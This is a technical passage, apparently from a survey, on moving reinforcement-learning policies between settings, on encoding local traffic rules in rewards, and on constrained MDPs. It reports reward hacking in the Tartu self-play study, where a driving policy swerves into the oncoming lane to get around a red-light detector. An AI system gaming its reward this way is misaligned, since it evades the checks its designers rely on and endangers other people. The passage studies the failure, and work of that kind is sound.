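Rectangularity can make the worst case worse than any real setting. In the heating example, it allows a building that loses its warmth within an hour, like the light one, but takes as long to warm up as the heavy one. The policy of heating only when the building is cold has a return of about 1.3 in this imaginary building, compared with 3.4 in the light building and 8 in the heavy one. Designing a policy to handle such combinations lowers its return in every real building.

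With large neural networks, engineers usually approximate the worst case. One approach trains an adversary that disturbs the policy, for example by applying destabilising forces to a robot. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) lists the usual problems as unstable or oscillating training and robustness to only a narrow range of disturbances. A method called EPOpt uses a less extreme objective, the average return over the worst-performing share of simulators. As that share grows from near zero to 100%, the objective moves from the worst case to the ordinary average. In the table, the policy that heats only when cold starts to score better than the one that always heats when the share reaches about 57%.

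### Choosing a few settings to train in

One can also train several policies and use the most suitable one in each setting. Cho and colleagues call their way of choosing where to train them model-based transfer learning. It relies on their straight-line model of how performance falls with distance from the source, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a policy in one setting and run it in all the others.
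2. From the results so far, estimate how well training would work in each untried setting. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives its own uncertainty.
3. For each untried setting, predict how much a policy trained there would improve on the best existing policy in every target, after subtracting the expected loss from the move. Uncertain settings receive a bonus.
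4. Train in the setting with the largest predicted improvement, and repeat.

The traffic tasks had 40 or 50 settings each and the control tasks had 100. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Policies trained | Ten traffic tasks | Twelve control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each setting | 40 to 100 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| One policy with the context as input | 1 | 0.606 | 0.696 |
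| Settings chosen at random | 15 | 0.759 | 0.890 |
| Model-based transfer learning | 15 | 0.767 | 0.900 |

Training fifteen policies can work better than training a hundred because training sometimes fails, and a good policy from a nearby setting then performs better than a bad one trained for the setting itself. Cho and colleagues report that their method matched the standard approaches with up to 43 times fewer training samples. But choosing the training settings at random worked almost as well, so most of the gain comes from having several policies to choose from. The method also handles only one varying quantity at a time, while buildings differ in many ways.

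Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a follow-up called SD-MBTL, which detects how performance varies across the settings and then picks a selection strategy to match. The paper's own method starts with one policy trained across all the settings, makes several copies, and continues training each copy in its own region. During this training, a program fits a curve to each copy's progress in every setting, predicts where further training would help most, and divides the remaining budget accordingly.

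The original policy for a simulated four-legged robot reached the required score in 31% of 1,000 settings with varying gravity and friction. Further training on all the settings did not change this. Three specialised copies with equal budgets covered 26% of the settings, and three with planned budgets covered 88%. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On 50 manipulation tasks, planned budgets covered 74% and random ones 71%. The method tests every copy in every setting to find the best one, so it requires a simulator of each setting.

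### Moving a model of the building

Another option is to transfer a model that forecasts how the building behaves and train a controller around it. *ADAPT* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model, called a world model, for heating and cooling. It uses recent readings to predict what the indoor conditions would be if the equipment kept its current settings. Training penalizes the model when its predicted temperatures violate a heat-balance equation, which adds up the heat from neighbouring zones, outdoor air, sunlight, people and equipment. The model learns the equation's coefficients from data, so nobody has to measure the walls.

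They trained it on one season in a simulator of a seven-zone office in Hebei, China, and tested it on the other. The figures are typical errors in room temperature, as a percentage of the average.

| World model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| With heat-balance penalty | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| Same model without the penalty | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| MambaFormer, a sequence model | 43.2% | 34.0% |
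| Variational autoencoder | 45.0% | 38.2% |

The penalty helps, but the difference between this type of model and the other two is larger. A penalty five times as heavy gave an error of 9.3% from winter to summer, nearly as bad as no penalty.

Yang and colleagues also moved the model between Stockholm and Arizona, in both directions, in a simulated data centre. Controllers using it saved more energy and kept temperatures closer to the permitted range than those using the other world models. The building and equipment were the same in both places, so the test covered only a change in climate. The data centre also has no windows, and its servers produce most of its heat.

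The world model stayed frozen after its initial training, but the controller then learned online for a million steps. That is about nine and a half years in the office, where each step lasts five minutes. The experiments therefore show that a forecaster can transfer, but the controller would still need a simulator of its new building.

### When the rules contradict each other

Training across many versions of physics can make a policy cautious, and caution often works in all of them. A car that brakes early is safe on both dry and wet roads. Caution can also handle some differences between laws. Suppose a right turn on red saves time worth 1 where it is legal and incurs a penalty of 10 where it is not, and the policy's inputs don't show which rule applies. If more than one in eleven training intersections ban the turn, maximising average reward makes the policy wait at every red light, which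 obeys the law everywhere but wastes time where the turn is legal. With a small enough penalty, the policy would turn everywhere and break the law wherever the turn is banned.

No cautious choice exists when one place requires what another forbids. Suppose a car trains on empty, unmarked roads, half of them in countries that drive on the left and half in countries that drive on the right. The correct position is 2 metres to one side of the centre line, and the penalty is the squared distance from it. At y metres from the centre line, the average penalty is

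½(y − 2)² + ½(y + 2)² = y² + 4

which is smallest at y = 0. Domain randomisation therefore teaches the car to drive down the middle of the road, and so does the worst-case objective. If three-quarters of the roads were in countries that drive on the right, the best average position would be 1 metre right of the centre line, which is still wrong in both kinds of country. Biedenkapp makes the same point with a minimal example in which the action and the context are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only if they differ. Without the context, a policy has no way to know which action is right.

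A memory helps only if the policy's experience differs between the two places. A policy could soon infer which side to drive on from oncoming traffic, but not on an empty road. Biedenkapp gives the legal example of a car that leaves the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, and must obey a limit as soon as it crosses the border. It cannot wait to infer the rule from other drivers. He argues that policies should receive such rules explicitly, and expects encoding them to be difficult. A speed limit is a number, so a policy trained at several limits may handle one in between. A country's name would not help the policy in the same way if that country was missing from training, which is one reason to give it the text of the rule instead.

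## How a reward function carries local rules

A policy can't work out from physics whether a red light permits a turn, so someone has to supply the rule. In reinforcement learning, the usual way is to penalise breaches during training. An engineer who does this needs a detector that decides when a breach has occurred, a penalty for it, and a weight that sets how much the penalty matters next to the rest of the reward:

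r = r_task − Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ · dᵢ

For rule i, dᵢ is 1 at any step where the detector registers a breach and 0 otherwise. The penalty pᵢ may depend on circumstances such as the car's speed, and wᵢ is the weight.

The map data, offence definitions and penalties in a reward function can all be local. A red-light detector needs a definition of the offence and the positions of the stop lines, which come from a map of one city. Penalties differ even between test suites. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA, an open driving simulator, penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, the scoring ignores red lights and rewards progress, so running one can raise the score.

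The right weight also depends on local conditions unrelated to the law, such as how long red lights last. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where reaching a goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds at a light lowers the present value of a goal on the far side by about 3%, and waiting two minutes lowers it by about 33%. A penalty of 0.1 for running a red light would therefore make the car wait at the short light and run the long one. They avoided this by capping red lights at 10 seconds during training. The policy has no memory of how long it has been waiting, and they found that it also stops at the much longer lights in the benchmarks. If an engineer tunes a weight by training in a city with short red lights, it could still be too low for a city with long ones, which is one reason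 weights need retuning after a move.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers also add rewards that have nothing to do with rules, to guide learning when the real reward is rare. A robot footballer that earns a reward only for goals may never score one by accident. But if it also earns a reward for touching the ball, it may learn to touch the ball over and over and never shoot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward, and they identified a form that is safe. The engineer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state, and adds

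F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the task moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on where the run started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

The same cancellation makes shaping useless for prohibitions. Suppose an engineer assigns a potential of −10 to being in an intersection on red and 0 to every other state, with γ = 0.9. A car that enters on red receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. When it leaves at the next step, it receives 0 + 10, which discounting reduces to 9, cancelling the penalty. The engineer could instead record the offence in the state and keep the potential at −10 for the rest of the drive. The car then receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1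 at every later step, and these rewards also add up to 9 after discounting.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not have this form (apart from rescaling the reward) can change which policy is best, as a penalty that forbids something must.

Someone moving a policy can therefore divide the reward into two parts. They can keep or drop the old city's shaping terms, which in theory affect only the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential made for the wrong city is then a poor first guess, which experience can correct. Local knowledge still helps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) cites maze experiments in which a reward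 based on the shortest path, which depends on the map, worked better than one based on plain distance.

The theorem, however, concerns the best policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may never reach. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* also notes that the guarantee does not keep an agent out of dangerous states while it learns. The classical proof also requires a fixed potential, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) observes that in many current systems the guidance changes during training, as estimates improve or people's feedback shifts.

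### What a written reward is evidence of

An engineer writes a reward with particular settings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not cover, and drives through it.

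They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants rather than as a definition of it. Their assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. If w is the true reward, w̃ the written one and M̃ the training setting, then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃] )

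where β expresses how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible true reward. On dirt and grass, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so what Alice wrote can't distinguish them. The robot draws a sample of plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them at each step, which takes it around the lava.

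In small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps, robots using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. The robots using inverse reward design did worse because they had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's output, which is a non-linear transformation of the raw readings.

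The same reasoning applies to laws. A reward written for Albany has no penalty for turning right on red after a stop, which is good evidence about Albany but no evidence about Manhattan. Inverse reward design helps only if the agent's inputs distinguish the two places. If they don't, the agent will turn on red in Manhattan with full confidence. Suppose the engineer adds an input for "turning on red inside New York City". It was always zero in Albany, so any weight on it fits the written reward equally well, and an agent that plans for the worst case will wait for the green light.

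The same caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava will also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that asking the designer will often be better. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and treats each of these as evidence about a single true reward. That suits a car that must drive in sun and in snow, but two contradictory traffic codes have no single true reward behind them unless the jurisdiction is one of the features.

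### A reward written for Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) documented in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* what happens when a reward written for one city is used under another set of rules. They trained a policy that they hope to run on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, using a simulation built on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the moving vehicles, and no recordings of human drivers. Each episode put 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, along with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

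The reward has eight terms. Here v is the speed in metres per second, and a step lasts a tenth of a second.

| Event | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint | +0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the edge of the road | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
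| Distance from the lane centre | small bonus near the centre, rising penalty away from it, per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Angle to the lane | penalty for facing the wrong way, tiny bonus for driving parallel, per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving forward at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step | fixed |

Most of these terms would suit any city. The red-light term encodes a traffic law, and so does the angle term, because the map records which way each lane runs. No term covers speed limits, giving way or pedestrian crossings.

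Sisask and colleagues left stop signs out of the reward function because the map stores them as the same kind of line as yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They treated every such line as a yield line and attached no penalty to crossing it, since a driver at a yield sign has to stop only if other traffic requires it.

They then tested the policy in CARLA, which counts a violation whenever a car fails to stop at a stop sign. They watched recordings of 117 violations:

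- In 62%, the intersection was empty or the car had no need to interact with the vehicles there.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of the violations in the first group would have been ordinary driving at a yield sign. Those in the last group would be bad driving under either sign, so the merged map category does not explain all the violations.

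The red-light violations had a different cause. The reward did penalise running a red light, but training used a different definition of the offence from CARLA's. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the violations and estimated that about 84% occurred when the light turned red after the car had already crossed the stop line. In training, the detector registered an offence if any part of the car touched the line while the light was red. CARLA registers one if the car has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes, even if it is already past the line.

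In the other 16%, the policy exploited a gap in the detector. The red line spans only the lane that enters the intersection, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line, and went through on red without a penalty. This manoeuvre is more dangerous than the offence the penalty was meant to prevent. It is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy collects the reward in a way its designer did not intend.

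Sisask and colleagues suggest a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. That would close the gap, but it would also penalise cars that had entered legally just before the light changed, unless the detector recorded when each car crossed the line.

### Rules without a reward term

The policy received the stop lines as an input even though no reward depended on them. To find out whether it used them, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters on the Tartu map between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road wrongly gave way to the car on the side road. When they hid the lines and repeated the test, the behaviour changed in only one of the 63 cases, because supplying a rule as an input has almost no effect if training never penalises breaking it.

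The cars had learned to negotiate by avoiding collisions, but they had not learned who has priority. Since every car in training ran the same policy, any consistent way of settling an encounter would work. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of pure self-play, which can produce driving conventions that work among copies of the same policy but are incompatible with people.

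Pedestrians fared somewhat better. When someone was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian walked across, the car stopped in front of the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and cut in front in 15%. One rule, turning from the correct lane, emerged almost completely. In 128 scenarios that began in the wrong lane for a turn, the car started the turn from the wrong lane only once.

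A penalty for failing to give way would be hard to write. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general method for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. The answer depends on what both cars did over several seconds, and temporal logic deals with statements about such sequences of events. They suggest adding human driving data for rules of this kind.

### Comparison with Gigaflow

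The Tartu project tried to reproduce the approach of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose Gigaflow policy scored far better on the same three CARLA test sets. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with a factor that shrinks with each infraction. Violations are per kilometre. The Tartu figures are for its Transformer, the better-studied of its two models.

| Test set | Driving score, Tartu | Driving score, Gigaflow | Red-light violations, Tartu | Red-light violations, Gigaflow | Stop-sign violations, Tartu | Stop-sign violations, Gigaflow |
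|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 29 | 93 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Traffic rules account for part of the gap in CARLA, and so do navigation errors, since the Tartu policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios. Collisions don't explain most of it, as Sisask and colleagues describe the two policies' collision rates there as broadly similar. The policies are much closer on Waymax, a benchmark made from recorded American traffic, where they score 96.4 and 99.2. The Waymax score used here counts only collisions, driving off the road, and progress.

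Unlike the Tartu Transformer, Gigaflow trained on distorted copies of CARLA's own maps. It also had about ten times as many parameters and gathered about 9,500 years of driving experience, compared with 57 years for the Tartu Transformer. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap a better reward would close.

The two rewards may not even have differed on stop signs. The main text of *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* lists a penalty for running stop signs, but its appendix defines the penalty only for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and could not resolve it. They were also puzzled by Gigaflow's few red-light violations, because as far as they could tell it modelled traffic lights much as they did. An engineer who wants to reuse a policy needs to know which rules its reward contained, and the published description is unclear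 about stop signs.

Gigaflow handles driving on either side of the road with one reward term. Its training maps include mirror images, and the policy receives the direction of the nearby lanes as an input. The term rewards facing along the lane and takes the lane's direction from the map, so it teaches the policy to keep right on one map and left on its reflection. The policy scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, slightly above the previous best, without training on any of its recordings, which include left-hand traffic.

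### Reward conditioning

In both projects, the simulator draws a set of reward weights for each vehicle at the start of each training episode, uses them to calculate that vehicle's reward, and gives them to the policy as inputs. The policy becomes π(a | s, w), where w is the list of weights. This is called reward conditioning. It works like giving a heating policy the floor area of a house, except that the input describes what the policy is rewarded for.

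The immediate purpose is to make vehicles drive differently from one another. A vehicle with a low weight on collisions drives recklessly, and the others learn to cope with it without seeing its weights. But the inputs can still be adjusted after training. Gigaflow has 12, including a red-light weight from 0 to 1 and a collision weight from 0 to 3. Lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights to reach its goal. With weights chosen for safety, Gigaflow vehicles travelled more than 3 million km in simulation between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the policy drives like a good driver in recorded data. An operator could do this separately for each city without retraining.

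Sisask and colleagues found that vehicles kept to the lane position set by their inputs, except near the right-hand limit of the range, where the road edge may have left too little room. Pairs in which both vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Raising the weight on leaving the road had an effect only at the bottom of its range, up to 0.25.

An operator therefore can't count on a higher weight to produce stricter compliance. In the CARLA tests, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its training maximum, and the policy still drove around red lines through the oncoming lane. The detector registered nothing when this happened, so the weight had nothing to multiply. The operator also can't use the inputs to add a rule. No setting will make the Tartu policy stop at stop signs, because no term in its reward depended on them. And a policy that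 has trained with a red-light weight of zero has run red lights without penalty, so anyone who controls the inputs can turn that rule off.

### Scoring actions against the UK Highway Code

A separate program can hold the rules and mark each action a policy proposes, so the rules need not be built into the simulator. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does this for three parts of the UK Highway Code. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and text and outputs throttle and steering. The policy first learned to copy an automated driver in CARLA from about 20,000 images and was then refined with reinforcement learning.

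A second, frozen vision-language model turns each image into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting. A logic program uses these facts to decide which of three checks apply:

- Speed. Rule 125 advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. The program sets one threshold each for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest.
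- Following distance. For Rule 126, the program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road conditions and type of vehicle.
- Priority. For Rule H, which protects pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, the car must begin to slow down in a defined list of situations at junctions and crossings.

For each image, the policy proposes four actions. A simple model of the car's motion projects where each action would lead a moment later, and the action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The rule reward is the average of these scores plus 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied. The total reward is the rule reward minus an imitation penalty, which is the squared difference between the proposed action and what the automated driver did.

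The update compares the four actions with one another. In Dr. GRPO, the best-performing variant, each action's advantage is its reward minus the four actions' average reward, and training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. In this invented scene, two rules apply, and the automated driver keeps its speed although a pedestrian is waiting.

| Proposed action | Rules satisfied | Rule reward | Imitation penalty | Total | Advantage |
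|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 of 2 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.86 |
| Coast | 1 of 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | −0.025 | +0.04 |
| Keep speed | 1 of 2 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | +0.09 |
| Accelerate | 0 of 2 | −1 | 0.04 | −1.04 | −0.98 |

Braking is still the preferred action even though the automated driver did not brake. This matters because that driver was often a poor example of how to follow the Code. After copying the driver, the policy met the speed check on icy roads only 43.6% of the time.

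Dagda and colleagues tested the policy on about 3,600 images it had not trained on. Each rule's score, on the scale from −1 to +1, is an average over the images where that rule applied.

| Measure | After copying only | After rule-based training (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed, all rules | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 1.00 |

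The policy trained only by imitation had an overall pass rate of 92.9%, but it never slowed for a pedestrian when the priority check required it. Rule-based training corrected this but did little for following distance, which depends on what the car in front does.

These figures come from an offline evaluation, in which the policy predicted actions for recorded images and its choices did not affect what it saw next. The policy also became more hesitant, braking in 38.7% of straight-road decisions, compared with about 30% under the other two variants. The reward does not count completing the journey, so the test could not show whether that hesitation would hold up traffic.

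The pass rate also measures compliance with thresholds that Dagda and colleagues chose. Rule 125 doesn't specify a speed for a wet bend, so another team could set a different one. The team used the same checks to calculate the training reward and to score the test. If the vision-language model fails to report a pedestrian, the priority check does not apply, and neither the reward nor the test score reflects a violation.

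To move this policy to another country, an engineer would write new checks and repeat the reinforcement learning, which Dagda and colleagues leave for future work. The rules are easier to find and replace than Tartu's stop lines, but they are not independent of one another. Because the reward averages over the rules that apply, satisfying one adds 2.05 when it applies alone but only about 0.2 when ten apply. At that level, copying an automated driver that ignores the rule could earn the policy more reward than obeying it. Removing one rule can also increase violations of another. When Dagda and colleagues retrained the policy without the speed check, violations of the priority rule rose from zero to 5.4%, and without the following-distance check they rose to 4.4%. Anyone who replaces one rule therefore has to test the others again.

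## Rules as constraints kept separate from the reward

The right weight for a rule can depend on how long red lights last or how many other rules apply, because a single reward adds goals and rules into one number. A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, keeps them apart. At every step, the agent receives a reward and, for each rule i, a separate cost cᵢ that is zero or positive. Each cost has its own limit dᵢ. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define the task as finding the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect every limit:

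maximise over π: J(π), subject to J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here J(π) is the expected return, and J_cᵢ(π) is the expected discounted sum of cost i. An engineer might assign a cost of 1 to each red light the car runs and set a limit of 0.0001 per drive. Training finds the weight on the cost, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. Measuring the cost still requires a detector, and the Tartu cars that drove around the end of the red line would incur zero cost here too.

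### Turning a limit into a price

The standard method gives each cost a price. With one cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost and cannot be negative. Suppose an engineer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). The engineer's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return within the limit:

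max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: L(π, λ)

Training algorithms reverse the order, fixing λ and then improving the policy. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, cite a proof that the order makes no difference to the best attainable value in a constrained MDP. Training then alternates between two steps:

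1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

The second step moves λ in the direction that lowers L. This raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and reduces λ, though never below zero, while the policy is below the limit.

### A worked example

An agent chooses a number x, earns a·x, and incurs a cost of c·x². The cost limit d is 0.25. One could think of x as the speed of a delivery robot, a as the value of speed, and c as the danger of the street. The Lagrangian is

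L = ax − λ(cx² − d)

For a given λ, its slope in x is zero at x = a / (2λc). A higher x always earns more, so the best choice uses up the whole allowance, which means cx² = d and x = √(d/c). Equating the two expressions for x gives the right weight:

λ = a / (2√(cd))

With a = c = 1, the weight is 1 and x is 0.5. The table shows what happens when the agent moves to a target where speed is worth twice as much, or to one where speed is four times as dangerous.

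| Setting | Right weight | Best x within the limit | x under the old weight of 1 | Cost under the old weight | Cost of keeping x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: a = 1, c = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target: a = 2, c = 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Target: a = 1, c = 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1 |

In the first target, an agent retrained with the old weight incurs four times the permitted cost, although the frozen action would have been fine. In the second target, the old weight makes the agent too cautious, so it earns half the reward it could, while the frozen action incurs four times the permitted cost. The stated limit is the only part of the source solution that remains correct in both targets, so neither the weight nor the trained policy can be relied on after a move.

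Even the limit transfers to a new setting only if its units mean the same thing there. For example, a limit of 0.25 per drive is twice as strict per kilometre in a city where drives are twice as long.

Moving to a new target also means solving the problem again there, and doing that by trial and error breaks the limit. Suppose the agent starts in the first target with λ = 1, finds the best x for the current λ in each round, and then updates λ with a step size of 1. Its costs in the first five rounds are 1, 0.33, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, all above the limit. With a step size of 2, λ overshoots to 2.5 after one round, and the agent becomes too cautious.

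Belouadah and colleagues describe the same pattern in full-scale training, where the multiplier λ lags behind the policy and the cost oscillates around the limit. They add a temporary term to λ whenever the policy is over the limit. The term grows with the excess and shrinks where a small change in the policy would change the cost sharply, since a strong correction there would overshoot. It disappears once the policy is back within the limit, so the solutions of the constrained problem stay the same. In their navigation and locomotion tests, policies returned to safety faster and kept more of their reward, although they could still exceed the limit on the way.

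### The same limit in a harder task

A limit can be correct in the target setting and still rule out every useful policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) mainly studies how to learn constraints from people's judgements, but it also tests one limit on six simulated robot tasks. In three of the tasks, a robot runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a set speed. In the other three, a robot has to reach a place, push a box or press a button, and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. The figures below are for PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the Lagrange multiplier update and was given the true costs in this test.

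| Task | Usual limit | Return at the usual limit | Return at a limit of 20 | Cost at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 19.7 |
| Goal (reaching a place) | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Push (pushing a box) | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| Button (pressing a button) | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 18.5 |

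The policies for Push and Button stayed within the limit of 20, but their returns fell to 38% and 29% of their earlier levels. Li and colleagues call this a collapse. The returns of all four methods they compared became too low to distinguish the methods in this test.

The running tasks had the opposite problem. When HalfCheetah's limit rose from 5 to 20, the policy quadrupled its speeding and gained 7% more return. The penalty update pushes a policy up to its limit, so whatever a loose limit allows is likely to become the policy's normal behaviour.

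Li and colleagues conclude that limits should scale with the difficulty of the task. That makes sense for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare algorithms, but an operator usually can't raise a legal limit just because a site is difficult. In the worked example, the highest reward possible within the legal limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25 on the more dangerous street, and restoring it would require a limit of 1. The operator would have to accept the lower reward, change the equipment or the street, or not use the robot there.

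### Averages, probabilities and prohibitions

A policy can keep its expected cost within a limit even though half of its runs exceed that limit. Suppose a careful policy has a return of 6 and a cost of 0.1, a fast one has a return of 8 and a cost of 0.4, and the limit is 0.25. If these are the only two options, the best solution is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin before each run. The average return is then 7 and the average cost is 0.25, but every fast run still has a cost of 0.4.

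Whether that is acceptable depends on how the legal rule works. Researchers use several forms of constraint, which suit different rules. In the table, C is the total cost of one run, such as a drive, a day or a year.

| Form | Condition | Kind of rule it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | A cap on the average emissions of a manufacturer's fleet |
| Probability | P(C > η) ≤ ε | A noise level that a site may exceed on at most one night in a hundred |
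| Total that must always hold | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | A cap on the water a farm draws in a year |
| Every step | h(s, a) ≤ 0 at each step | A ban on turning at a red light |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups the expected-cost and probability forms as cumulative constraints and contrasts them with constraints that apply at each time step. The third form comes from *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the last form, the function h is positive for forbidden actions.

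It is easy to choose a form of constraint that doesn't match the regulation. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of growing crops under limits on water and nitrogen that change as regulations change, but its mathematical constraint is on expected cost. If the regulation caps what a farmer actually applies each year, a policy that meets the cap on average could exceed it every other year.

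Discounting causes a further mismatch. Many definitions of a constrained MDP, including that of Belouadah and colleagues, discount costs in the same way as rewards. At γ = 0.99, an offence 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, whereas under a traffic code an offence counts the same whether it occurs early or late in the journey.

An expected-cost limit can sometimes stand in for a probability limit. If a car commits an undiscounted average of at most 0.01 offences per drive, then at most 1% of its drives can contain an offence. However, a car can meet the 1% limit and still exceed the 0.01 average. If it commits ten offences in one drive out of 200 and none in the others, only 0.5% of its drives contain an offence, but it averages 0.05 offences per drive. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable cost function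 can make the expected-cost form imply the probability form, although the two are not equivalent.

In theory, a limit of zero turns an expected-cost constraint into an absolute prohibition, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if they are zero in practically every run. The penalty method is badly suited to this case. In the worked example, the required weight a / (2√(cd)) grows without bound as d approaches zero, so no finite weight brings x down to zero.

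*AutoCost* (2023) reports that trained policies hovered around their limits instead of staying strictly below them. To force extra caution, *AutoCost* tested negative limits, which no policy can meet. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. Another algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, reached zero violations at a limit of −1, but its performance dropped significantly because its updates had in effect stopped considering the reward.

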